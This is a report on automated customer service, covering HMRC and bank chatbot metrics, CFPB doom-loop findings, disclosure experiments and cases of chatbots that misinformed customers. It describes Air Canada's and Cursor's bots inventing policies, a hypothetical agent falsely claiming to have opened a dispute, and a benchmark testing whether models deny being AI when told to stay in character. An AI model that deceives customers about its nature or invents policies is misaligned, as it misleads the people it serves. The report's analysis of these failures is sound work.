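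The National Audit Office learned more about the callers' experience by testing HMRC's chatbot and reading more than 600 internal documents. It also found that HMRC had expected its score to improve when it stopped taking some calls. But HMRC's systems couldn't track a person from the phone to the website, so the auditors couldn't find out what had happened to the people HMRC deflected.

At both agencies, a headline figure could improve while callers were no better off. In each case another figure would help reveal it:

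| Headline figure | How it could improve without helping callers | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| HMRC: share of attempts answered | End more calls after a recorded message | Share of all calls that human agents answer |
| HMRC: average wait | Cut people off sooner than 70 minutes | Number of callers cut off |
| Social Security: average speed of answer | Get more people to accept callbacks | Average wait for a callback |
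| Social Security: customers served | Count more unhelpful answers from the bot | Survey of people who spoke only to the bot |

The agencies already collected the information for the first three checks. The survey would cost money, but an agency can ask a small random sample of callers a few days later whether they got what they needed. The survey would also identify callers who thought the bot had answered their question and later found that it hadn't.

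HMRC has promised callbacks as part of a new phone system due in 2026-27. If HMRC counts callbacks as Social Security does, its reported average wait will fall as soon as callers start accepting them, even if callers wait just as long to speak to someone.

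## Bank chatbots that kept customers from a person

No public auditor seems to have tested American banks' chatbots the way the National Audit Office tested HMRC's. The best evidence of how they treat customers comes from a June 2023 study of chatbot complaints by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that applies consumer law to banks and lenders. Much of the industry still used scripted chatbots, and many of the problems customers described follow from how those programs work.

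### How a scripted chatbot handles a message

The designers start with a list of topics. For each topic they write the words or sample sentences that signal it, the details the bot must collect and a stored response. When a customer sends a message, the program goes through these steps:

1. It matches the message to a topic. The simplest bots look for keywords or make the customer pick from a menu. More advanced ones score how well each topic fits and choose the highest score, provided it passes a set threshold.
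2. It asks for any missing details, such as which card the customer means.
3. It returns the stored response, sometimes with account data filled in, or starts a fixed procedure such as locking a card.
4. If no topic fits, it falls back on a generic reply like "Sorry, I didn't understand", usually followed by a menu.

An invented bank's list might include these topics:

| Topic | Keywords | Details needed | Stored response |
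|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | balance, how much | Account | The current balance |
| Recent transactions | charge, payment, purchase | Card | The last ten transactions |
| Lost card | lost, stolen | Card | Lock the card and send a new one |
| Disputed charge | dispute | Transaction | A link to the dispute form |

Suppose a customer finds an $84 debit card payment to an unfamiliar shop and types, "What is this $84 charge?" The bot matches the word "charge" to recent transactions, prompts for the card, and lists ten payments, including the $84. The customer answers, "I never bought that." This contains none of the bot's keywords, so it replies with an apology and buttons for its three most popular topics, which don't include disputes. The customer presses "Recent transactions", the closest option, and gets the same list again.

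The customer could get past the list by typing "dispute", but may not think to use the bank's word for the problem. A bot that scores possible topics can fail the same way. If "What is this $84 charge?" scores 0.7 for recent transactions and 0.2 for disputes, a threshold of 0.6 produces the same useless list. Raising the threshold would make the bot fail to understand more often, and lowering it would make the bot answer the wrong question more often.

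The designers could break the loop by having the chatbot transfer the customer to a person after the second failure. That takes very little programming, but the bank has to employ someone to receive the transfer.

### What the CFPB found

The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* draws on complaints from the public, banks' press releases, market research, news reports and academic papers. It found that the ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots. By one market-research estimate, 98 million people, or 37% of the population, used a bank's chatbot in 2022, though that percentage fits the adult population better. Bank of America's bot, Erica, had handled more than a billion interactions with nearly 32 million customers by October 2022.

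The bots varied a good deal. Capital One and Bank of America had trained theirs on real conversations, and some bots could move money or pay bills. The CFPB accepted that chatbots are available at any hour and can answer basic questions. It also said they save about 70 cents per contact, but that figure came from a 2017 forecast.

The study quotes eight complaints, dated from June 2020 to January 2023. In the earliest, someone had received a debt collection notice for money they said they didn't owe. The phone system required account details, and the chat repeatedly prompted them to log in. "I don't have an account, how can I login?" they wrote. Another customer had a credit card payment due that day and couldn't get past a virtual assistant that "kept sending me in circles". They expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record.

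In a third complaint, a chat agent promised a customer that the bank would open a dispute and provide a conditional credit within 48 hours. The following week, a second agent confirmed that nobody had opened the dispute and made the same promise. That promise was also broken, and the customer ended up talking to a third agent. These agents may well have been human, since the CFPB was discussing both chatbots and "highly scripted representatives" at that point. If so, the complaint shows that staff who follow scripts can also lose track of a dispute.

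Other customers couldn't get an answer that fitted their situation, or couldn't reach a person about money that a company was holding. One spent two weeks trying to reach someone about a credit report that a mortgage company couldn't open, although the automated service said the report was available. Two more had bots that didn't work: one bot kept asking which account the customer meant, and the other froze on the typing screen.

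The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) uses the term "doom loop" for a chatbot conversation in which a customer keeps getting the same unhelpful replies and can't reach a person. It says these loops often begin when a customer has a problem the bot can't handle. They waste time and can also lead to late fees or cause someone to miss out on a legal right. In a press release, the CFPB advised banks not to use a chatbot as their main service channel when it clearly couldn't meet customers' needs.

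According to the study, chatbots are harder to use for people with limited access to technology and for people with limited English, because a bot that responds only to certain phrases is harder to use in a second language. The study doesn't single out older people, but Sweet (2023) does in *Customer service chatbots used by banks raises concerns for consumer watchdog*, an Associated Press report based partly on an interview with the CFPB's director, Rohit Chopra. That would fit the experiment with phone menus, in which older people rarely recovered from an error, but neither the study nor the AP report gives a figure for chatbots.

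Two of the CFPB's warnings rest on weaker evidence. It feared that bots built on language models would give wrong answers about money, but it cited tests from early 2023 of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Bard, in versions now several generations old. It also suggested that companies might choose bots because they are less likely than people to waive a fee. That incentive is plausible and resembles the one behind payout caps at complaint desks, but the article the agency cites is about software that sets apartment rents.

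The CFPB makes a better case that competition won't correct bad service. Customers usually find out how hard it is to reach a person only after they have opened an account and something has gone wrong. They can't choose some companies at all, such as the firm that collects their mortgage payments.

### What complaints can and can't establish

A complaint can show exactly how a system fails. For example, a chat that requires a login will fail anyone without an account, and one clear complaint is enough to identify that fault. Reading complaints also takes little effort and helps find problems that designers didn't anticipate.

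These eight complaints about various companies don't show how often a system fails. The CFPB doesn't say how many complaints mentioned chatbots, or how many chats ended badly. The eight complaints would be compatible with either a thousand or a million of Erica's first billion interactions ending in a loop.

The complaints could also overstate or understate how bad the service is. People rarely write to a regulator about a chat that went well, so complaints make service look worse than it is. But many customers who give up have never heard of the CFPB, and those with limited English are probably less likely to write. The study gives only the customer's side of each case.

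The CFPB quotes a survey in which 80% of people who had used a chatbot came away more frustrated and 78% then needed a person. According to Inman's *Regulators are tracking complaints about deficient financial chatbots* (2023), the 78% comes from UJET, which sells contact-center software and so had an interest in the result. The figure also doesn't measure how often bank chatbots fail.

Consumer Reports, a consumer nonprofit, later ran a better survey. *Customer service and digital chatbots* (Chien, 2024) describes this nationally representative poll of 2,035 American adults. Among people who had used customer service chat, 58% of those who thought they were talking to a bot didn't get the help they wanted, compared with 21% of those who thought they were talking to a person. Nearly half of those who thought they were talking to a bot had trouble reaching a human agent.

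The true gap could be smaller, because people were guessing whether they had dealt with a bot or a person, and they may have assumed that useless replies came from bots and good ones from people. It could also be larger, because companies tend to give bots the easier questions. The survey supports the CFPB's general concern, but it covered all kinds of companies, and banks could be better or worse than average.

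### When a dispute legally begins

A bank's duties don't depend on its software recognizing a dispute. For debit cards and electronic transfers in the United States, the main rule is Regulation E. Under it, a customer reports an error by giving "notice", orally or in writing. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, a Federal Reserve publication, the notice must:

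- reach the bank within 60 days after it sends the statement that first shows the error;
- let the bank identify the customer's name and account number;
- indicate why the customer believes there is an error, with its type, date and amount as far as possible.

Customers don't have to mention Regulation E or use the word "dispute" to give notice of an error. In the invented example, the bank knows who the customer is because they have logged in to its app. They have mentioned an $84 charge, seen it in the list and written that they didn't make the purchase. That is arguably a complete notice, even though the bot logged the message as one it couldn't interpret.

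RSM's *Regulation E error resolution and common pitfalls* explains that the bank's deadlines start when it receives the notice. A bank normally has ten business days to investigate, or longer if it temporarily credits the money. It may ask for written confirmation of an oral notice, but it can't wait for the confirmation before investigating. If the confirmation doesn't arrive within ten business days, the bank doesn't have to provide the temporary credit.

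So a bank could use up its whole investigation period without knowing it had begun. A bank that had told customers to report errors at a particular phone number or address might argue that a chat message doesn't count, but that argument would be weak if its bot never sent the customer there. The customer may give up or assume the chat was enough, and could miss the 60-day limit if a regulator or court later agreed with the bank.

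Human agents make this mistake too. The consulting firm Wipfli writes in *Regulation E* that it sometimes finds frontline staff who don't pass error notices to the right department. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* lists failure to start an investigation promptly among banks' common violations. A bot will mishandle the same wording every time, whereas one careless employee affects only their own customers. But the bank can correct the bot for everyone at once.

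A bank could measure how often its chatbot fails to open a case by sending it several hundred real messages in which customers reported an error and counting how many lead to an open case. Including messages from people who write English as a second language would show whether the bot misses their reports more often. Credit cards would need a separate test because they come under Regulation Z, which has different rules on notice of errors.

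More broadly, section 1034(c) of the Consumer Financial Protection Act requires banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets to respond in good time when customers ask for information about their accounts. In an advisory opinion that October, the CFPB (2023) said a bank might break this law by making customers wait too long, submit the same request several times, or deal with a chatbot that doesn't understand or adequately answer them. The duty applies even if the customer has never heard of the law. The CFPB had never brought a case under section 1034(c) before the opinion.

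### The plan for a rule against doom loops

In August 2024 the Biden administration announced a campaign against companies wasting people's time. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches New Effort to Crack Down on Everyday Headaches* (2024) said the CFPB would begin work on a rule to let customers of financial companies reach a person by pressing a single button. The agency also planned rules or guidance identifying when banks' use of chatbots is illegal, including when customers believe they are speaking to a human being.

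A single button is easy to understand and to enforce, but it doesn't add people to answer calls. Chien's memo, which Consumer Reports sent to the CFPB in December 2024, supported a rule but warned that the button could make waits much longer and raise banks' costs. Longer waits are plausible, since HMRC's callers waited a long time even when recorded messages kept millions of others out of the queue.

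Chien suggested limiting the number of menu levels before the option of a person appears. That would keep some simple calls out of the queue, though customers with urgent problems would still lose time. She also wanted financial companies to meet minimum standards on every channel, and proposed measures that included:

- the share of people who got the information they were looking for, counted separately for bots and staff;
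- the share of problems solved in a single call;
- the share of complaints that customers abandoned partway through.

The CFPB was still at an early stage when the memo arrived, and the administration changed the following month. In May 2025 the new leadership withdrew the advisory opinion on section 1034(c), along with dozens of other documents. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the bureau criticized the opinion for reading a ban on fees into the law but didn't discuss the passage on chatbots. The law still applies, and state attorneys general can bring cases under the same act. But the CFPB's opinion that a bad chatbot might break the law is no longer in effect, and the bureau said it would reduce its enforcement to what the law requires.

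The CFPB seems neither to have proposed the doom-loop rule nor to have formally abandoned it. The bureau's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025) describes its plans for June 2025 to May 2026 as mostly updates to earlier projects and reviews of recent rules. The notice doesn't mention chatbots or customer service, but it leaves most individual projects to a separate list. In its *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* (2025), the bureau says it withdrew more than a dozen final and proposed rules.

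The agency also had fewer people to write a new rule. *Funding Haze and Deregulatory Pursuits* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Covington, reports that the agency's staff had fallen from 1,700 to about 1,300 by early December 2025 and that its funding was less than half of its recent annual budgets. The agency probably won't act on the rule or the Consumer Reports memo for now. States have begun to act instead. From January 2027, California will require businesses to try to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

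### What a language-model agent would fix

A language-model agent would almost certainly recognize "I never bought that" as a dispute, since it reads the message in the context of the earlier conversation. The customer wouldn't have to guess the right keyword. People with limited English could gain the most, because they could write in their own language. Chien notes that Klarna, a Swedish payments company, says its agent works in 35 languages.

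Chatbots that understood customers better would probably have solved few of the eight problems in the CFPB's study. The customer with a payment due might have found the right page. But the person without an account would still have faced a login screen, the two broken chat windows would still have failed, and the customer whose money was on hold would still have needed someone with the power to release it.

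To help with a disputed charge, the agent must be able to open a case in the bank's records. Otherwise, it can explain the dispute process clearly and politely, but the bank will still have no case on file. It might also tell the customer that it has opened a dispute when it hasn't, repeating the problem in the third complaint with a more convincing message. A bank can guard against this by having its case system, rather than the language model, issue the confirmation and case number.

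Banks have good reason to be careful about letting software pay out money, but letting a chatbot open an investigation is a much smaller step. Once a customer has given valid notice, the bank has to investigate anyway, so opening a case adds no new obligation. A human agent or a separate fraud check can decide later whether to pay.

There is little public evidence of how well banks' language-model agents handle disputes. In late 2024, about 11% of banks offered an early generative assistant, according to figures Chien cites. That year, American Banker's *White House, CFPB take on 'ineffective, time-wasting chatbots'* reported that financial companies were much more likely to use generative AI internally than to offer it to customers.

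The most detailed results come from Nubank, whose agent resolved more customer contacts without a human after it gained tools and other improvements. This fits the view that a chatbot needs the authority to act as well as the ability to understand customers. But the test concerned missing cards, where the bank and the customer usually want the same thing. Their interests may differ over a disputed charge, which may cost the bank money. Commonwealth Bank in Australia reversed job cuts that it had tied to a new voice bot.

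Customers still doubt banks' chatbots, and experts think banks have more work to do to make them credible, according to *Consumers don't trust banks' chatbots. Can this be changed?* (Crosman, 2026). *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 American adults for Parloa, which sells AI service agents. In that poll, 25.9% chose "talking to a bot that doesn't understand me" as their worst customer service problem, ahead of long hold times at 22.8%. Only 13.6% trusted AI with a complex request, but 85% said they would be likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. The results cover all industries, not just banking. They also don't distinguish scripted bots from newer ones, so some of the distrust may come from years of being misunderstood by scripted bots.

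A bank that installs a capable chatbot still has to decide when customers can leave it and who will take over. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a Chatbots Behaving Badly blog post about rules proposed in New York City, points out that a log can show that a customer reached a person without showing whether that person corrected the charge. If the employee can't open a dispute either, the customer has waited longer and still has the same problem.

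## Experiments on telling customers they are talking to a machine

Customers in a chat window often can't tell whether a person or a program is answering. In the Consumer Reports survey, respondents had to guess. Companies have to decide whether to tell customers. Many offshore call centers faced a similar decision about their human agents' names and location, and chose to hide both. Several experiments have measured how disclosure (telling customers that they are dealing with a machine) affects sales, ratings and people's willingness to use the bot.

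### A sales call from a bot

The best-known experiment took place at a financial services company in Asia. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 of its customers to receive a sales call from either a human agent or a voice bot. The calls were highly structured, and it was the company that phoned the customers. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, lists the moments at which the bots disclosed what they were. With two kinds of human agent, this made six groups of callers:

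- inexperienced human agents;
- proficient human agents;
- bots that never disclosed;
- bots that disclosed at the start of the call;
- bots that disclosed at the end of the conversation;
- bots that disclosed only after the customer had bought something.

The undisclosed bots sold about as well as the proficient human agents, and four times as well as the inexperienced ones. When the bot disclosed at the start, the purchase rate fell by almost 80%. Setting the inexperienced agents' rate at 1 gives a rough comparison:

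| Caller | Relative purchase rate |
|---|---|
| Inexperienced human agent | 1 |
| Proficient human agent | about 4 |
| Bot, undisclosed | about 4 |
| Bot, disclosed at the start | about 0.8 |

A bot that told customers it was a bot still sold about 81% as much as a beginner, since 4 × (1 − 0.797) ≈ 0.81.

*Frontiers* attributes the drop to customers' perceptions. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They thought the bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the same kind of bot did well with customers who didn't know. The result held after accounting for hang-ups and people who didn't respond. Late disclosure and earlier experience with AI both reduced the effect.

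The experiment took place before companies had language-model agents, and it tested sales calls rather than customer service. Someone who gets an unexpected sales call loses little by hanging up, and learning that the caller is a machine gives them a convenient reason to do so. But a customer who calls about a lost card still needs help after hanging up on the bot. Disclosure at the start should therefore drive away fewer people in customer service, though the experiment doesn't show how many fewer.

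Bots don't match skilled people on every kind of call, either. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied calls to borrowers who had missed a payment. AI callers recovered substantially less money than human callers. Switching to human callers after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later the borrowers whom AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment. They were also more likely to miss later payments. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) suggested in an earlier draft that AI is worse at getting people to make promises that feel binding. A company that doesn't tell customers they are talking to a bot can't assume the bot will do as well as a skilled human agent.

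### The motive to conceal

Suppose a bot makes 10,000 sales calls at ten cents each, and each sale is worth $50. If it conceals what it is and sells to 4% of customers, the company makes $20,000 from 400 sales, or $19,000 after the cost of the calls. If it discloses at the start and loses 79.7% of those sales, about 81 remain, and the company makes roughly $3,000. One honest sentence has cost it $16,000. (The 4%, the $50 and the ten cents are invented.)

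The researchers' own universities noticed the commercial lesson. The Fox School of Business added "provided you don't reveal it's a chatbot" to the headline of *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020). The company in the example has a strong motive to hide that customers are talking to a bot, but it doesn't need to, since the bot makes money even when customers are told.

In customer service, companies have a different motive for hiding that the agent is a bot. A customer who believes a person is answering has no reason to ask for one, so hiding the bot could raise the containment rate even if the bot solved no more problems. The sales experiment did not measure this effect, but it follows from how companies calculate containment.

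None of this shows that concealment is good for customers. Luo and colleagues counted purchases, which may not leave buyers better off. In the INFORMS release, Luo argues that bots benefit consumers by reducing hassle and allowing lower prices, but the published abstract includes no measure of either. Some customers may have turned down a useful product out of prejudice against machines, while others may have bought something from a pleasant voice that they would have refused on reflection. The researchers would have had to track buyers' cancellations, complaints and missed payments to find out which was more common.

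A company gives up very little by telling customers after a purchase that they were talking to a machine, because the notice can't change their decision to buy. Knowing earlier would apparently have changed many people's minds, but by then the information is no longer much use to them.

### Why identical service gets a lower rating

Disclosure can also lower ratings when customers aren't getting an unexpected sales pitch. *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots* (Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues, 2023) found that people rated identical service lower when it came from a bot than from a person. The evidence comes from six laboratory and field experiments, according to a summary for business readers, *Creating Customer Service Bots That People Don't Hate* (Boegershausen, Castelo and colleagues, 2023).

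University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023) describes experiments in which participants dealt with coffee shops, hotel booking agents and phone companies. The researchers sometimes told people that their chatbot was human. Participants who thought they had a bot gave lower ratings whether or not they were right, so poor performance by the bots can't fully explain the lower ratings.

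Castelo and colleagues trace the lower ratings to a belief that companies automate to cut costs at customers' expense. Dean's respondents thought much the same about phone menus in 2008. This belief is hard to call a bias, because cost usually is the first consideration. A customer who marks the company down for using a bot may be judging its motives accurately, and hiding the bot would raise the rating only by withholding evidence of those motives.

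The remedies fit this explanation. A price discount removed the gap between bot and human, presumably because customers then shared in the savings. In another experiment, a bot that answered every question and was far faster than a person also got a higher rating. Castelo advises companies that can't yet afford a good bot to consider waiting instead of installing a bad one.

The size of the penalty also depends on the setting. Werner's *Robots at Your Service* reports a meta-analysis of 327 experiments with nearly 282,000 participants, which found that in many service contexts people respond to machines more favorably than is often assumed. The meta-analysis covers physical robots and other algorithms as well as chatbots, so it can't provide a figure for the effect of disclosure in a service chat, but it suggests that a drop of 80% is unusual.

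People sometimes prefer a chatbot to a person. UX Psychology's *Do Users Prefer Chatbots Over Humans?* describes work by Jin, Walker and Reczek (2024) on people shopping for embarrassing products, who can respond better to a chatbot if it is clearly identified as one. Disclosure helps these customers because they can only relax once they know that no person is reading. Someone who has to explain an overdue bill might feel the same way.

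### Humanlike bots and angry customers

A company can tell customers they are talking to a bot and still give it a human name, a face and a chatty manner. In *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues tested how these human features affect angry customers, who are common at complaint desks.

The researchers began with 461,689 chats from 2016 and 2017 between a mobile phone company and its customers in one European country. The bot appeared as a cartoon of a young woman, with a name and a web page listing her likes and dislikes. The researchers counted how often each customer used the bot's name, as a rough sign that the customer was treating it like a person. They measured anger by the share of angry words.

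Angry customers who used the bot's name gave lower ratings, while using it made no clear difference among customers who showed no anger. This is weak evidence by itself because only 7.5% of chats had a rating, the result was on the edge of statistical significance, and a chat that is already going badly may lead an angry customer to use the name sarcastically.

Four experiments provided stronger evidence. In one, 201 people imagined that they had bought a camera for a trip and it had arrived broken. Half also imagined a late delivery, time on hold and being passed between representatives. Each person then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", who had a face and spoke in the first person. Both bots gave the same help, and neither clearly solved the problem.

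The later experiments used a similar story about a customer choosing a camera. These are the average scores from angry participants:

| What participants rated | Scale | Plain bot | Humanlike bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the bot | 1–5 | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| The company | 1–7 | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Intention to buy | 1–7 | 3.57 | 2.73 |
| The company, in the final experiment | 1–7 | 4.63 | 3.90 |
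| The company, after a warning about the bot's limits | 1–7 | 4.25 | 4.32 |

Crolic and colleagues think that giving a bot a name and a face raises customers' expectations, and that angry customers punish the company when the bot falls short. Participants expected more of Jamie, the humanlike bot, beforehand (5.50 out of 7, against 4.94 for the plain bot) and thought no better of it afterward. The statistical evidence linking those expectations to the lower intention to buy was weaker. When the bot answered the questions, the humanlike version did not harm the company.

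The warning in the last row told customers that some situations were too complex, that the assistant was "just a bot" and that they shouldn't get their hopes too high. It removed the penalty for the humanlike bot but didn't help the plain one, which scored slightly lower with the warning. On these results, a company with a plain bot doesn't need to warn customers about its limits. A company whose bot has a face should either lower customers' expectations or use a bot without a face for complaints.

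Anger seems to matter more than unhappiness in general. People who read a sad version of the story rated Jamie higher than the plain bot (2.53 stars versus 1.90).

These experiments don't test what happens when a company hides that its agent is a bot. In the one experiment that measured whether participants knew, they were fairly sure they had chatted with a bot, even when it had a name and a face. Disclosure alone therefore didn't protect the company from the raised expectations.

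### The fear of being passed on

Customers may avoid chatbots for reasons that have little to do with talking to a machine. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025), an earlier version of *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, begins with a survey of 400 people about a recent service contact. More than three-quarters of chatbot users had waited under a minute, compared with a third or fewer of those who used human agents. But the chatbots had solved only 34% to 42% of problems, compared with 79% to 87% for human agents.

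The researchers turned this tradeoff into a choice between two ways of spending time. One option was to wait in line for a human agent who always solved the problem. The other was to start at once with a bot that might fail, and after a failure to wait in line and see the human agent anyway. The average time with the bot option is

T = b + (1 − p) × (w + s)

where b is the time with the bot, p is the chance that it solves the problem, w is the wait after a failure and s is the time with the human agent. If each stage takes 20 seconds and the bot succeeds half the time, T is 20 + 0.5 × 40, or 40 seconds. Going straight to the human agent also takes 40 seconds. If the bot succeeds 75% of the time, T falls to 30 seconds, and anyone who only wants to save time should pick the bot.

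Each participant made 33 such choices and then had to sit through three of them, so the choices had consequences. When the bot was quicker, the share choosing it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than the formula recommends.

Most of this reluctance remained when the researchers removed every mention of bots and humans and offered people a choice between two unlabeled sequences of waits. People disliked the uncertainty, and they disliked having a second stage even when they knew it was coming. Adding the labels "chatbot" and "live agent" made no detectable difference when waits were short, and reduced use of the bot somewhat when waits were twice as long. In two separate tests where the bot and the human agent performed identically, about half of the participants chose the human agent (56 of 113 and 49 of 100).

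That need not conflict with Castelo's finding that people rate identical service lower when a bot provides it, because a customer may willingly use a bot and still think less of the company for having it. Castelo's participants were rating a business that might be saving money at their expense, while Kagan's were choosing how to spend the next minute and had no company to resent.

Kagan and colleagues then tested two kinds of information that might overcome the reluctance:

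- **Candor about limits.** One bot admitted when it couldn't solve a problem, while another always offered a solution, right or wrong. With short waits, candor raised use of the bot by five to ten percentage points in the cases where it saved time. With longer waits it had no clear effect.
- **Average total times.** Stating the average time for each option raised use of the bot by up to 20 points when waits were long, and had no significant effect when they were short.

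Even the "long" version averaged only about 80 seconds in total, so these figures are only a rough guide to how someone facing half an hour on hold would behave. The bot was also just a series of prompts to click. In another test, where research assistants played the human agents, people avoided the bot slightly more, which suggests that tests using labels alone understate people's dislike of machines.

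Participants also chose the bot more often when the wait for a person after a bot failure was shorter. In a simulation based on their choices, Kagan and colleagues gave customers whom the bot had failed a 10% shorter wait than those who went straight to the human queue. That alone cut staffing costs by 11.5% to 14.7% in the cases where it helped most, because more people were willing to try the bot first. Companies that make it hard to reach a person in order to keep customers with the bot may be discouraging them from starting with it.

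### Asking a language-model agent what it is

The participants who recognized Crolic's bots as machines had plenty of clues, including drop-down menus and fixed replies. A language-model agent gives far fewer clues, because it can answer an unexpected question in ordinary prose or, in some systems, speech. Customers may have to ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the answer depends on the model and its instructions.

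*RealityTest* (2026) tests whether a model admits to being AI when a customer asks. The model plays a bank's customer service representative, in text or speech, and helps a customer with an unfamiliar charge from a subscription service. At some point the customer asks whether it is a person. In one version the model has no instructions about its identity, in another it must "always stay in character", and in a third it must "never say you are AI". *RealityTest* also varies how long the conversation has lasted before the question, and puts each question to each model five times because a model can admit to being AI in one conversation and deny it in the next.

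Even companies that don't mean to deceive anybody should pay attention to the middle instruction. A manager might add it to keep the bot polite and on topic, without thinking about what "Jamie" should say when a customer asks if she is real. The safest solution is to put the disclosure where the model can't alter it, such as in a fixed label in the chat window or a recorded sentence before the bot speaks. The company should still test what the bot says when asked, because showing the label while the bot denies being a machine would be worse than either alone.

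Disclosure may cost companies less now than it did in 2019, since experience with AI softened the effect then and many more people have it now. But much of their experience with service bots has been bad, and Gartner's survey showed that a bad experience puts many people off. The old figure of 80% is therefore a poor guide to the effect of disclosure today.

The Alibaba experiment offers some indirect evidence. Chats suited to its language-model agent got lower ratings, which could be because people rate a bot lower for being a bot, as in Castelo's account, or because the bot solved problems in a more irritating way. The ratings can't separate these explanations, because Wang and colleagues randomized which workers had the bot, not what customers were told about it. Their finding on early transfers is more useful here, since it suggests that transferring customers to a person early can offset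 much of the dislike.

Disclosure also becomes harder to word when people and software share the work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) examines another Alibaba experiment, in which about half of 5,940 human agents had a generative AI assistant while they chatted with customers. All of these customers could truthfully be told "You are talking to a person." They would then know who was responsible for the reply, which is probably what most of them care about, but not how much of it the person had written.

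### Which disclosures hurt, help or do nothing

Announcing a bot at the start of an unrequested sales call reduces sales. In customer service, telling customers only that they are talking to a bot will probably lower ratings a little if the bot is no better than a person, because it prompts customers to think about why the company is using one. There is little reason to expect the notice to make the bot worse at solving problems.

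Notices help when customers can act on them. If people learn that a bot can track a parcel but can't approve a refund, that it usually takes two minutes and that they can press a button to reach a person, they can decide sensibly whether to start with it. The notice has to be accurate. If the button leads to a 40-minute queue, customers are likely to get angry, and angry customers gave the bots in Crolic's research their worst scores.

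Telling people they are talking to a bot makes little difference to their choices when the bot and a human perform equally well and the wait is short. Disclosure after the sale has no effect on the customer's decision.

A company could test different notices on its own service line without deceiving anyone. It could tell a random half of its customers only that they are talking to a machine, and give the other half a notice that also includes the bot's limits, the usual waiting time and a button for reaching a person. Because ratings partly reflect what people think of automation, the company should also check how many problems each group got solved, how many people contacted it again within a week, and how many of those who pressed the button reached someone who could help.

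## Chatbots that invented policies and promised refunds

Customers who know they are talking to a bot may still be unable to tell whether its answer is right. In the best-documented case, a bereaved passenger followed advice from Air Canada's chatbot, lost several hundred dollars and took the airline to a tribunal.

### What Air Canada's chatbot said

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. While booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website that day, Moffatt asked the support chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The bot replied that people who needed to fly immediately, or "have already travelled", could claim the lower rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to an Air Canada page that contradicted it, according to which the airline didn't consider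 requests after the trip.

Moffatt also phoned the airline that day. A human agent said the bereavement fare would be about $380 (Canadian) each way, but there is no evidence that the agent mentioned when to apply. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the refund on November 17. Months of e-mails followed. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an Air Canada employee admitted that the bot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot.

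The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which means a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who relies on it. Moffatt had to establish five things:

| Requirement | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, because it was selling Moffatt a service |
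| The statement was untrue or misleading | The bot's advice contradicted the airline's own page |
| The airline was careless | It hadn't taken reasonable care to make the bot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | Customers have no reason to know which part of a website is right |
| This caused a loss | Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it couldn't be liable for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would also excuse the airline whenever a human agent misinformed a customer. Rivers summed up the argument more narrowly, as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for itself, and called it "a remarkable submission". His summary is often repeated as the airline's actual argument. He answered that the chatbot was part of Air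 Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The tribunal made two $10 errors in adding up the fares, so by its own figures the damages should have been $670.88.

### Probably a scripted bot

Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presents the case as an AI hallucination, in which the bot fabricated a policy, but a scripted bot seems more likely. The chat took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The reply, with its formatting and link, also reads like a stored paragraph, which would be easy to "update". If the bot was scripted, either a person wrote the mistake or the airline changed its policy without changing the bot.

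The company can fix a mistake in a stored answer for everyone at once, as with the banks' scripted bots. A language-model agent is harder to correct because it may give the right answer to one customer and a wrong one to the next.

Moffatt also had better proof than most people have after a phone call, because the screenshot showed exactly what the bot had written. If a human agent had given the same advice by phone, the case might have depended on whether the airline had kept a recording.

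### A rule that Cursor never made

In April 2025, some programmers who used the AI coding tool Cursor found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them e-mailed customer support and soon received a reply from a bot called "Sam". The reply described Cursor as designed for "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek, but Cursor had no such rule.

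*Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025) recounts that the reply sounded official and the user did not suspect that Sam was a bot. After the user posted about it on Reddit, other customers took the post as confirmation that the policy had changed. Many programmers switch between machines every day, so the change would have made the product much less useful to them. Fortune reported a wave of cancellations. Moderators of Cursor's Reddit forum later deleted the user's post.

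Cursor apologized and said customers could use several machines. Michael Truell, one of its founders, said a change meant to make logins more secure seemed to have caused the logouts. He said the company would now label support e-mails that AI had written.

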